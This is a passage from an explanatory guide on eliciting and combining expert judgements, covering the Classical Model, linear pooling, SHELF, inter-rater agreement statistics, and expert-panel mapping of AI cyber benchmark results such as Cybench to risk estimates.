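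The linear pool gets wider as the experts' estimates move apart, but its median of 36 falls between 30 and 40, a range to which Dan and Eve each give only about a 1% chance.

Quantile averages have often been badly overconfident on real panels. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that quantile averages scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy on 18 of 33 professional panels and below 0.001 on nine. Equally weighted linear pools scored below 0.05 on only one of the 33, the Great Lakes panel on invasive species.

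The difference was smaller in the reef study. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues reanalysed its eight groups in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. The median group's 90% ranges contained 10 of the 13 true values with quantile averaging and 11 with linear pooling. The linear pooling ranges were wider, covering about 42% of the span of everyone's answers, compared with 25% for quantile averaging.

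Linear pooling also tends to give better single estimates than averaging the experts' medians. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was quite close to 200. Across 570 such questions, the average of the medians was typically off by about 1.5 times as much as the median of the pool.

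Some statisticians still recommend quantile averaging. The argument for it is strongest when the experts on a panel are well calibrated but disagree, because their linear pool will be too wide. But most experts are overconfident, and the linear pool's extra width makes up for some of that.

### Earning weights on test questions

In the Classical Model, an expert's weight is their statistical accuracy on the test questions multiplied by their informativeness. Dan's statistical accuracy was 0.014 and Eve's was 0.55. Suppose Dan's informativeness is 1.0 and Eve's is 0.5. The products are 0.014 and 0.275, so Dan gets about 5% of the weight and Eve gets 95%. Their weighted pool has a 5% value of 21, a median of 59 and a 95% value of 80. Dan's small weight hardly moves the median, but it nearly halves the 5% value, which was 40 for Eve alone.

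If the model's cut-off for statistical accuracy were 0.05, Dan would get no weight and the panel's answer would be Eve's. The analyst usually tries several cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combination the best score on the test questions.

In the version analysts use most, an expert's weight also varies by question. Someone who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar topic gets less weight only on that question. On 12 of the 33 panels, this version gave all the weight to one expert, which can be hard to explain to the others.

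### The record on held-out questions

By 2006 analysts had carried out 45 professional studies with the Classical Model. Cooke and Louis Goossens published the data as the TU Delft database so that other researchers could compare ways of combining experts. These early studies varied in design, with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 test questions. The 33 panels from 2006 to March 2015 that Colson and Cooke added were more uniform, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. The panels' clients included the European Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security.

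Performance weighting got a higher combined score (statistical accuracy times informativeness) than equal weighting on 32 of the 33 panels. Its score was typically about 3.4 times as high. But this comparison was in-sample: the analysts scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, asked in 2008 whether the weights would also do better on new questions.

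The answers to the target questions rarely become known, so researchers compare the methods by cross-validation on the test questions. For a panel with ten test questions, Colson and Cooke set the weights with eight of them and scored both combinations on the other two. They repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight and averaged the scores. Performance weighting did better on 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of it doing better on at least 26 panels would be about 0.001.

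Its combined score was typically only about 1.4 times that of equal weighting, down from 3.4. Colson and Cooke call this loss the out-of-sample penalty. On the held-out questions, the weighted combinations had only about three-quarters of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted ones but were about twice as informative. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range.

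Weighting therefore produced much narrower ranges that were somewhat less accurate. A score based on two questions penalises overconfidence only mildly. A perfectly calibrated combination would average a statistical accuracy of about 0.56, and one whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 70% of the time would average about 0.40. The overconfident combination would still score higher if it were a little over 1.4 times as informative. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of accuracy small, because statistical accuracy typically differs by a factor of about ten thousand between experts on the same panel. That spread is a good reason to avoid the worst experts, but equal weighting was already more accurate here. Someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises could reasonably read these results as favouring equal weights.

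Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found the same pattern with 16 more panels. Across all 49 panels, performance weighting did better on 42, although its average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting. About three-quarters of the 530 experts on these panels had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, a similar share to that on the first 33 panels.

The results behind the average also vary widely between panels. On a panel about Asian carp invading Lake Erie, performance weighting scored about twice as high as equal weighting on the held-out questions. Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues (2014), in *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, had already found that it kept its lead in both accuracy and informativeness on that panel. On a panel listed as "San Diego", performance weighting scored less than half as high as equal weighting,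 although it had scored much higher in-sample.

Weighting helped most on panels whose best expert was well calibrated. The number of experts and the number of test questions made little difference.

Weights based on so few questions can also be unstable. A panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi set the weights using different sets of 13 of those questions, eight experts got some weight from at least one set. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the set. Cooke and his colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general, but not the particular weights of any one panel.

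### Leaving out one question at a time

Clemen's own test gave a less favourable result. He left out one test question at a time, set the weights using the others and scored the prediction for the missing one. Performance weighting did better on 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same test to more of the early studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weighting in an analysis of 28 panels, but no significant difference in one of 40.

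Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting, and Colson and Cooke explain why with a coin example. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the expert who expects heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined forecast gives tails a probability of only 32%. If one of the heads is left out, the forecast gives heads only 32%. The combined forecast therefore always leans away from the result it is tested on, although weights based on all ten tosses would have worked well. Leaving out two tosses at a time reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

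Justin Eggstaff and colleagues ran the most extensive test, splitting the test questions of 62 early panels in every possible way. Colson and Cooke combined the panels that didn't overlap with their own. Averaged over all the splits, performance weighting did better than equal weighting on 54 of 73 panels. Cooke invented the Classical Model and helped write most of these analyses, but the data are public and Eggstaff's team also found an advantage for performance weighting.

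### Are some experts really better?

Weighting makes sense only if the differences between experts are more than luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested this by shuffling the answers within each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. Each shuffle created imaginary experts, who had one real expert's answer to the first question, perhaps another's to the second, and so on.

If luck explained all the differences between experts, shuffling would have no effect on average, and the real experts' average statistical accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions on two or three of the 49 panels. It did so on 20. The paper estimates that luck alone could explain the differences on about a fifth of the panels.

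This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others, at least at the test questions.

### Is weighting worth the cost?

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because expertise is so hard to measure reliably. According to Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Bolger and Rowe also calculated that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts.

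*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a response in the same journal, objects that Bolger and Rowe ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. The 1,546 judgements are also less of a problem than they seem, since differences on real panels are often far larger than 0.1. But the public data come from panels that analysts set up to use the Classical Model. None of these analyses randomly assigned similar panels to different methods, so they can't show whether the effort of weighting would have been better spent on something else, such as more discussion.

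Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding. If a panel can answer 20 questions in a day and ten are test questions, only ten are left for the decision. Somebody also has to write the test questions and find the answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi reply that most of the work in a typical study goes into wording clear questions, which any careful study needs. They see the shortage of qualified analysts as the bigger obstacle.

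### What averaging, discussion and weighting each contributed

The Australian Department of Defence wanted to know how many aircraft of a certain type it would lose if it bought them. It had never flown this type, so it needed experts to adjust other countries' figures. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues describe in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability* how the department combined IDEA with the Classical Model, which let them measure the effect of each step.

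Twenty experts completed both rounds, but the researchers could score only nine, because the other 11 had seen or already knew some of the answers to the test questions. Some of the 11 had misread the instructions and followed links they were supposed to avoid. The researchers scored the nine, all men, on 14 questions.

Before the discussion, the average expert's 90% ranges contained only 36% of the true answers. Averaging the nine experts' distributions with equal weights raised this to 93%, or 13 of the 14 answers. The pooled ranges were about twice as wide as the individual ones. Even so, the pool's combined score was 0.41, while no individual scored above 0.10.

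Discussion helped the individual experts more than the pool. Eight of the nine experts gave better ranges afterwards, typically containing two or three more of the true answers. The pooled ranges contained 13 of the 14 true answers both before and after discussion, and the pool's combined score rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.49.

Weighting narrowed the pool's ranges, which still contained all 13 answers. Before the discussion, the four versions of weighting the researchers tried had combined scores between 0.55 and 0.71. After it, all four scores fell, and two were lower than the score for equal weights. The researchers tested the weights on the same questions they used to set them, which makes weighting look better than it would on new questions.

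With only nine experts and 14 questions, the exact figures mean little. But averaging affected how often the ranges were right by far the most, and it was also the easiest step. The researchers collected the first estimates by emailing a spreadsheet.

The reanalysis of the reef study produced a similar result for weighting. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 or 0.60 with the two versions of weighting that optimise the cut-off. Both versions had the same statistical accuracy as equal weights, so the improvement came from narrower ranges. This comparison was also in-sample, and the researchers warn that weighting won't always help.

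### Combining probabilities of events

Performance weighting is harder to use for yes-or-no questions, because analysts need many more test questions to score probabilities reliably. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, looked for other signs of a good judge. They compared 21 ways of combining probabilities, using the predictions about 25 replications and, where possible, two sets of forecasts from the US intelligence community's tournament. Some methods gave more weight to people who stated narrower ranges, offered more reasons, changed their minds after discussion or did well on a quiz.

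The choice of method made little difference. On the replication questions, Brier scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15, and on the other two sets of questions the range was even narrower. The simple average and the median were usually among the worst. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues could not say whether the extra information was worth collecting.

The most consistent method was to take the simple average and push it away from 50%. The reason is that experts often know different things. If five people each have separate evidence that makes them 70% sure, their combined evidence may justify much more than 70%. With the setting used for the replication questions, an average of 60% becomes 77%, and an average of 70% becomes 94%.

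They had chosen the settings to fit outcomes they already knew. The method also works only if the average is usually on the right side of 50%, as it was for at least 84% of these questions. It would be a bad choice for rare disasters, such as those an AI risk panel might assess, because the same setting turns an average of 5% into about one in a million.

### Letting the group agree

In SHELF, the experts settle on a distribution together, which O'Hagan calls behavioural aggregation in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation with SHELF*. Before the discussion, each expert states a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters). The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group. Once the experts agree, the facilitator tells them what their distribution implies, and they can still change it.

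The argument for agreement is that a formula can produce an answer that makes no sense. Williams and colleagues worked with three specialists on a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. The specialists estimated the chance that the new test would be positive for patients whom the existing test would miss at first. In the equally weighted pool, values near 80% and near 100% were likely but 90% was unlikely, a pattern nobody had a reason to believe. The distribution the specialists agreed on was a more plausible compromise.

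A discussion can also show that one expert is mistaken. If Dan has counted only the attacks that make the national news, the best estimate is probably close to Eve's, and averaging would keep part of Dan's mistake. IDEA panels can correct such mistakes too. SHELF also has the experts agree on a single judgement, which adds the risk that they give in to whoever is most senior or stubborn.

Williams and colleagues also compared the methods on ten test questions. They scored the Classical Model by leaving out one question at a time. Lower scores are better in both columns.

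| | Squared error of the median | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst individual | 2,939.8 | 48.5 |
| Best individual | 24.7 | 40.2 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 |
| Classical Model | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 |

The Classical Model had the most accurate medians and SHELF had the best logarithmic score, which takes the whole distribution into account. The agreed distributions tended to be narrower than the pooled ones, which can be a sign of overconfidence, but on these questions the narrower distributions scored better.

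The comparison was not quite fair to either formula. Both used answers the specialists had given individually at home, when some were unsure what the quantities in the trial meant. SHELF had the benefit of a meeting that cleared this up. A fairer test would have collected private answers again after the meeting and averaged those. Leaving out one question at a time also puts the Classical Model at a disadvantage. With three people and ten questions, the small differences between the methods could easily be luck.

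Two of the three specialists had helped write the trial's funding application. SHELF facilitators ask experts to declare such interests, but agreement can't remove a bias that most of the group shares.

### When each method is defensible

Averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights is the safest default. It needs no test questions, and it was very rarely overconfident on the 33 professional panels. However, its ranges can be too wide to be useful, especially if one or two experts are far from the rest. The simple average is also a reasonable choice for event probabilities, since more complicated methods gained little.

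Performance weighting is worth considering when the experts are estimating quantities and have answered at least 10 to 15 relevant test questions. The analyst should also check the weights on held-out questions. Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights may be the better choice if performance weighting does better only on the questions used to set the weights. Even when performance weighting passes this check, its narrower ranges are a disadvantage if the decision depends on a rare, extreme outcome. For a government planning for the worst plausible cyberattack, a range that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide.

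Agreement suits a small panel that has a complicated question and a skilled facilitator but no good test questions. It is riskier when the experts can't speak freely, as on an AI panel drawn from competing developers. The analyst can compare the agreed distribution with an equally weighted pool of the experts' private estimates. If the agreed range is much narrower, the experts should be able to say which argument ruled out the rest of the pooled range.

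The decision-maker should also see the individual answers, whichever method the analyst uses. If half of a panel agrees with Dan and half with Eve, a median of 36 hospitals matches nobody's view. It would be more useful to know that the panel is split and what evidence would show which half is right.

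## Checking consistency within and between experts

Consistency checks don't require known outcomes, so an analyst can use them even on questions that nobody can ever score. They catch slips and misreadings before the analyst averages the answers.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

When a set of outcomes is exhaustive and exclusive, exactly one of them must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. Suppose an expert estimates how many American hospitals will turn ambulances away in 2027 because of attacks by AI agents, and gives 55% to none, 35% to between one and four, and 20% to five or more. These add up to 110%, so at least one of the probabilities is too high.

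An analyst can also check whether an expert has rated a part as more likely than the whole. The earlier question about five hospitals counted only attacks that FBI reports identify, and its companion question counted all attacks. An expert who gives 25% to the first and 20% to the second has made this error. Similarly, attacks on at least five hospitals can't be more likely than an attack on at least one, and an event can't be more likely to happen by the end of 2027 than by the end of 2028.

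An expert's conditional estimates limit what their overall estimate can be. If an expert gives the attacks a 10% chance under a new law and a 20% chance without it, their overall estimate has to lie between 10% and 20%. If they also think the law has a 40% chance of passing, their overall estimate has to be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

Estimated risk should also not fall as capability rises, if nothing else changes. If one AI model is at least as good as another at every step of an attack, an attacker with the same access to both should be at least as likely to succeed with the first. Language models acting as panel members sometimes break this rule. The analyst can apply this check only if the question holds access and safeguards fixed, because a developer may release the more capable model with stronger safeguards, which could lower the risk.

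For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a better Brier score under every possible outcome. Suppose an expert gives 60% to an attack and 60% to no attack. Whichever happens, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while answering 50% to both would give 0.50. Sending the answers back to the expert is still better than adjusting them by formula, because the expert may have misread one of the questions. Coherent answers can also be inaccurate. An expert who gives 99% to an attack and 1% to no attack passes the check, however unlikely the attack is.

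### Asking the same question twice

A test-retest check measures how much one person's answers vary when the evidence stays the same. The analyst has to disguise the second question, because people remember their first answer. For example, an expert might estimate in the morning that there is a 20% chance that five or more hospitals will turn ambulances away, and in the afternoon that there is a 90% chance that fewer than five will. The second answer implies a 10% chance of five or more, so the two estimates differ by 10 percentage points.

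Repeated questions are easier to disguise when experts rate many similar cases. An analyst who wants ratings of 40 descriptions of AI test results can repeat five of them with the model's name changed and the results in a different order. Experts have to rate both versions before the discussion, because otherwise a different rating may reflect a good reason to change their mind rather than inconsistency. Some experts will still recognise a repeated case, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

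The typical difference between an expert's two answers helps the analyst interpret the rest of the data. If that difference is 10 points, a 5-point gap between two experts means little, and so does a 5-point rise after a new benchmark result.

### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same rating, but some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose Fay and Gus each rate the severity of 20 possible harms.

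| | Gus: low | Gus: medium | Gus: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fay: low** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| **Fay: medium** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| **Fay: high** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |

They agree on 12 harms, or 60%. If they had used each rating as often as they did but handed the ratings out at random, they would have agreed on (8 × 8 + 8 × 8 + 4 × 4) ÷ 20 = 7.2 harms on average, or 36%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they covered:

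> Kappa = (0.60 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 0.38

Unweighted kappa treats a disagreement between low and high as no worse than one between low and medium. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more, often by the square of the distance, so a one-level difference counts as 1 and a two-level difference as 4. Fay and Gus were one level apart on eight harms and never two levels apart, for a total penalty of 8. With random ratings, they would on average have been one level apart on 9.6 harms and two levels apart on 3.2, for a total of 9.6 + 4 × 3.2 = 22.4.

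> Weighted kappa = 1 − 8 ÷ 22.4 = 0.64

If a disagreement of two levels is given a weight of 2 instead of 4, the result is 0.50. The same ratings can therefore give 60%, 0.38, 0.50 or 0.64, depending on the measure, so a published kappa means little unless the researchers say which version they used.

Kappa can also be low when raters agree almost every time. Suppose Fay and Gus both rate 18 of the 20 harms low, and each rates a different one of the other two high. They agree on 90% of the harms, but because each rates 95% of them low, they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance. Kappa is therefore about −0.05. This is a fair result if the purpose was to find the severe harms, since Fay and Gus never agreed on one.

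The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores from several raters. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. In its most common form, a rater who is always one point stricter than the others lowers the ICC, even if everyone ranks the items in the same order. By one widely used convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent.

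Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with chance disagreement, as weighted kappa does, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It pools all ratings to find the chance level, so a constant difference in strictness between raters counts as disagreement. Fay and Gus get an alpha of 0.65 with squared distances. Researchers usually want at least 0.80, and treat anything below 0.67 as too unreliable to support conclusions.

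### How well people agree about AI

Early ratings of AI harms showed almost no agreement between raters. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that helps people who build AI applications imagine possible harms. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the researchers, rated 989 harms collected by the study's participants. Three raters assessed each harm, rating how strongly they agreed that it was likely to occur and that it would severely affect the people concerned. The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

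The raters had to decide for themselves what "likely" and "severely" meant, which probably explains part of the low agreement. People listed more harms after using the tool, but the harms' ratings for likelihood and severity did not change significantly. With agreement this low, a real difference would have been hard to detect.

Detailed criteria do not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages written as if from people with mental health problems. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm, guided by a written description of each score. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed.

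The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on hallucinations or suicide than about those on attention-deficit disorder. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so they may have been giving one overall impression of risk twice.

The disagreement looks larger in these ICCs than in the scores themselves, which were typically about half a point from the average of the three. When most responses get similar scores, even small differences between raters are enough to produce a low ICC.

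The largest disagreement was over whether the AI had made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses 2 out of 5 on this factor. Of the 170 responses that another psychiatrist scored 4, the first scored 163 as 2. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which is worse than chance. A constant gap in strictness is enough to make alpha negative, so this result doesn't mean the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders.

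In interviews afterwards, the strict psychiatrist said that to score high, the AI had to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreement to three clinical outlooks. One psychiatrist looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and the strict one stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Because only one psychiatrist held each outlook, the study can't separate the effect of an outlook from that of a personal habit of scoring high or low.

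Averaging scores from more raters would make them look more reliable without resolving any of this. The reliability of an average of *k* raters is *k* × ICC ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC). The ICC for all the psychiatrists' ratings together was 0.27, which gives 0.53 for an average of three raters and 0.79 for an average of ten. The average rating from ten similar psychiatrists would therefore have "excellent" reliability, even though they would disagree with one another as much as before.

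### Do criteria, practice and discussion help?

Raters agree more easily about things they can look up. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) scored papers on eight research practices, such as independent verification, as absent, partial or met. A second coder scored three of the papers and matched the original scores in 83% of 24 cases (weighted kappa 0.79). The sample is tiny, and Navaie notes that the team was checking its own scoring system.

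Psychiatry has used explicit criteria on a much larger scale. Poor agreement between clinicians was one reason for its diagnostic manual, the DSM. According to Jafari and colleagues, kappa in field trials of the fifth edition ranged from 0.20 (poor agreement) to 0.78 (good agreement), depending on the diagnosis. Neither these trials nor the AI ratings included a comparison group without criteria, so they don't show how much the criteria helped. An organiser could find out by having half the raters score the first batch of cases before they see the criteria.

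*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives figures from before and after a discussion. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals, written by an AI model, from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The paper measures how often one person's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair. The other pair had not heard that person's discussion, so a match could not come from one partner persuading the other.

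Agreement was 53% for all preferences before the discussion, little better than chance, and 68% for strongly held preferences afterwards. Those two figures differ in both timing and confidence, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. Among strongly held preferences alone, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before and 65 after, that rise could easily be due to chance. Among all preferences, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. If discussion helped, it did so only for preferences that people felt sure about, perhaps because people learned when they shouldn't feel sure.

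The researchers also worked quickly, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

Baig and colleagues then built a test for AI models from 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance.

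Some models also failed simpler checks. Baig and colleagues repeated the same questions and also swapped the order of the two proposals. Swapping them changed Fable 5's probabilities by about 4 percentage points on average and Qwen3.7-Max's by about 25. Models that were less sensitive to order tended to match the researchers better, though the link was only moderate.

When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, models also often focused on how well each one answered it, although raters were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on these pairs, but there were only 18 such pairs.

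### Separating bias from noise

If there is a right answer, low agreement shows that at least some raters are wrong, but not whether their errors are all in the same direction or random. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) separated these two kinds of error in forecasts from the American intelligence community's tournament.

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the difference between information, bias and noise. The chance of two heads is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, so these forecasts vary because the forecaster has information. A forecaster who sees neither toss and wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first also says 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do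 with the outcome.

The statistical model assumes that an event happens when a hidden quantity *Z*\* is above zero, and that each forecaster acts on an impression of it, *Z*:

> Bias = average of *Z* − average of *Z*\*
>
> Information = covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*
>
> Noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z*\*

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Satopää and colleagues estimated all three parts from forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. Because the effect of one part on the Brier score depends on the other two, they changed the parts one at a time, in all six possible orders, and averaged the results.

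Training, teamwork and grouping the best 2% of forecasters together all improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training warned people about biases. Individuals tended to overestimate the chance that the status quo would change, with an estimated bias of 0.46 for those without training and 0.45 for those with it. The blog Entropic Thoughts, in *Forecasting Accuracy*, describes the effect on noise as small for training and large for teamwork.

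Noise has a wider meaning here than in a test-retest check. It includes lasting differences between forecasters that don't help predict the outcome, as well as overreaction to good evidence. Training could therefore have reduced overconfidence without changing the bias figure.

A panel on AI risk can rarely repeat this analysis, because it needs many questions with known outcomes. Each comparison in the tournament used between 87 and 191 questions. Without known outcomes, an analyst can measure how much the experts' estimates vary but not whether they all err in the same direction.

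Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021) that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, so it doesn't remove errors that the whole panel shares, however well the experts agree. Agreement is therefore a poor substitute for checking judgements against outcomes. For example, Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance, so two clinicians who agree about a patient could easily both be wrong. Agreement within one panel also may not extend to another, since two panels have disagreed about the same evidence on AI and cyberattacks.

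### Which disagreements to remove

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions of research proposals and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by main cause, so the share for each cause is approximate. The last column lists what might remove each kind of disagreement.

| Cause of the disagreement | Share | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | New evidence |
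| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A rule for the weights, which leaves the difference in values |
| One person misread the proposal | 17% | Asking people to restate it |
| One person didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Shared background reading |
| Both people found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer text |
| Doubt about how well the proposal answered its question | 5% | A clearer rule |
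| Other | 19% | Depends on the cause |

Misreading and confusing text account for about 23% of the disagreements. A clearer rule might remove another 5%, and giving everyone the same reading might remove another 9%. Better criteria would not resolve the largest group of disagreements, in which people expected different things to happen. An analyst who pushed these people to agree would make the panel look more certain than its evidence supports.

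Disagreements about values are harder to classify because they often look like disagreements about facts. Jafari and colleagues think no amount of measurement can settle the psychiatrists' dispute about the AI's limits, but part of it seems easy to settle. If the scoring form asked whether the response says it comes from an AI and not a professional, all three psychiatrists would probably give the same answer. They would still disagree about whether every response needs to say so. The organisation that runs the ratings can write a rule about this, and its raters will then agree more often, but only because the organisation has made that choice for them. It should publish the rule with the scores, so that a reader who shares the lenient psychiatrist's view knows why so many responses got a 2.

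## From AI test results to risk estimates

AI developers test whether their models can do things that would help a criminal, such as finding flaws in software. These capabilities are dual-use because they also help the people who repair the flaws. A test score is a risk indicator that measures what a model can do under test conditions, but the decision to release the model depends on how much it would raise the chance of harm. That increase also depends on who wants to cause harm, what stops them now, and whether they could get the model to help. No data set connects test scores to harm, so researchers have begun asking panels of experts to estimate how they are related.

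A typical question for the panel is "If this is the hardest test task that a model can solve, what is the chance that a criminal group using the model succeeds at this step of an attack?" The panel answers for an easy task, then for harder ones. The answers map test scores to probabilities, which an analyst can use for a new model without calling the panel back. Uplift is the increase over the chance of success without AI.

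AI safety researchers also use "dual-use" for safety research that may make AI systems more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It helps make models do what people want, which has also made them more valuable as products. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* suggests that researchers ask who else would like to use their work, and what it could do besides making AI safer.

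The essay offers no rating scale and no evidence that two people asking these questions about the same project would agree. An organisation that wanted ratings would have to test their reliability, for example by having several researchers rate the same 20 projects independently and calculating a weighted kappa. In *TASTE*, safety researchers agreed only modestly about the merit of research proposals, and side effects are probably no easier to judge.

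### The Cybench pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to build such a mapping in a two-hour online workshop. Most of them worked at SaferAI, a research organisation that studies AI risk management. In their scenario, a criminal group attacks a large American company, and experts estimated the chance of one step, that the group creates and deploys malicious software. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% for a group without AI, and the experts received that figure as a baseline. They were instructed to assume that the group had full access to the model, so their estimates don't account for the chance that safeguards would deny it access.

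The indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Each comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it, a rough measure of difficulty. Murray and colleagues picked five puzzles with solve times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours.

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol at high speed. For each puzzle, the experts had 7.5 minutes to read a description and give a first estimate, 5 minutes to discuss, and 2.5 minutes to revise. The psychologists who predicted replications had twice as long per question, and their questions were much closer to their everyday work.

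Nine of the twenty people invited took part, in two separate groups. Two had to leave halfway. The other seven answered everything, but Murray and colleagues excluded two of them because conversations after the workshop showed that they had misread the question. This left estimates from seven people for the first two puzzles and from five for the rest, three in Group A and two in Group B. The table gives each group's average after discussion, calculated from the individual answers.

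| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

Combining the groups, Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve practically everything in Cybench would raise the chance to between 40% and 65%.

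The groups were 16.6 points apart on average because they interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that a puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware has to handle many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a language model well. After the discussion, one member of Group B noted that they should think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

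Discussion brought estimates closer together within Group A but did not bring the two groups closer to each other. On the four-hour puzzle, Group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. Group B's two members started at 32% and 35%, and both ended at 33%. The gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. A client who hired only one of these groups would have seen experts in close agreement, and would have reported either 38% or 72% for the hardest puzzle, depending on the group.

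Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because the study had no outcomes to check against. Murray and colleagues suggest that Group B's estimates could serve as a minimum. That minimum would depend heavily on two or three people, and their estimates may still be too high for a minimum even if their argument is cautious.

Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Participants asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. They also noted that some puzzles take a long time because they are tedious rather than difficult. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new puzzle, although Group A's average fell once. Showing the puzzles in a random order would have reduced this tendency.

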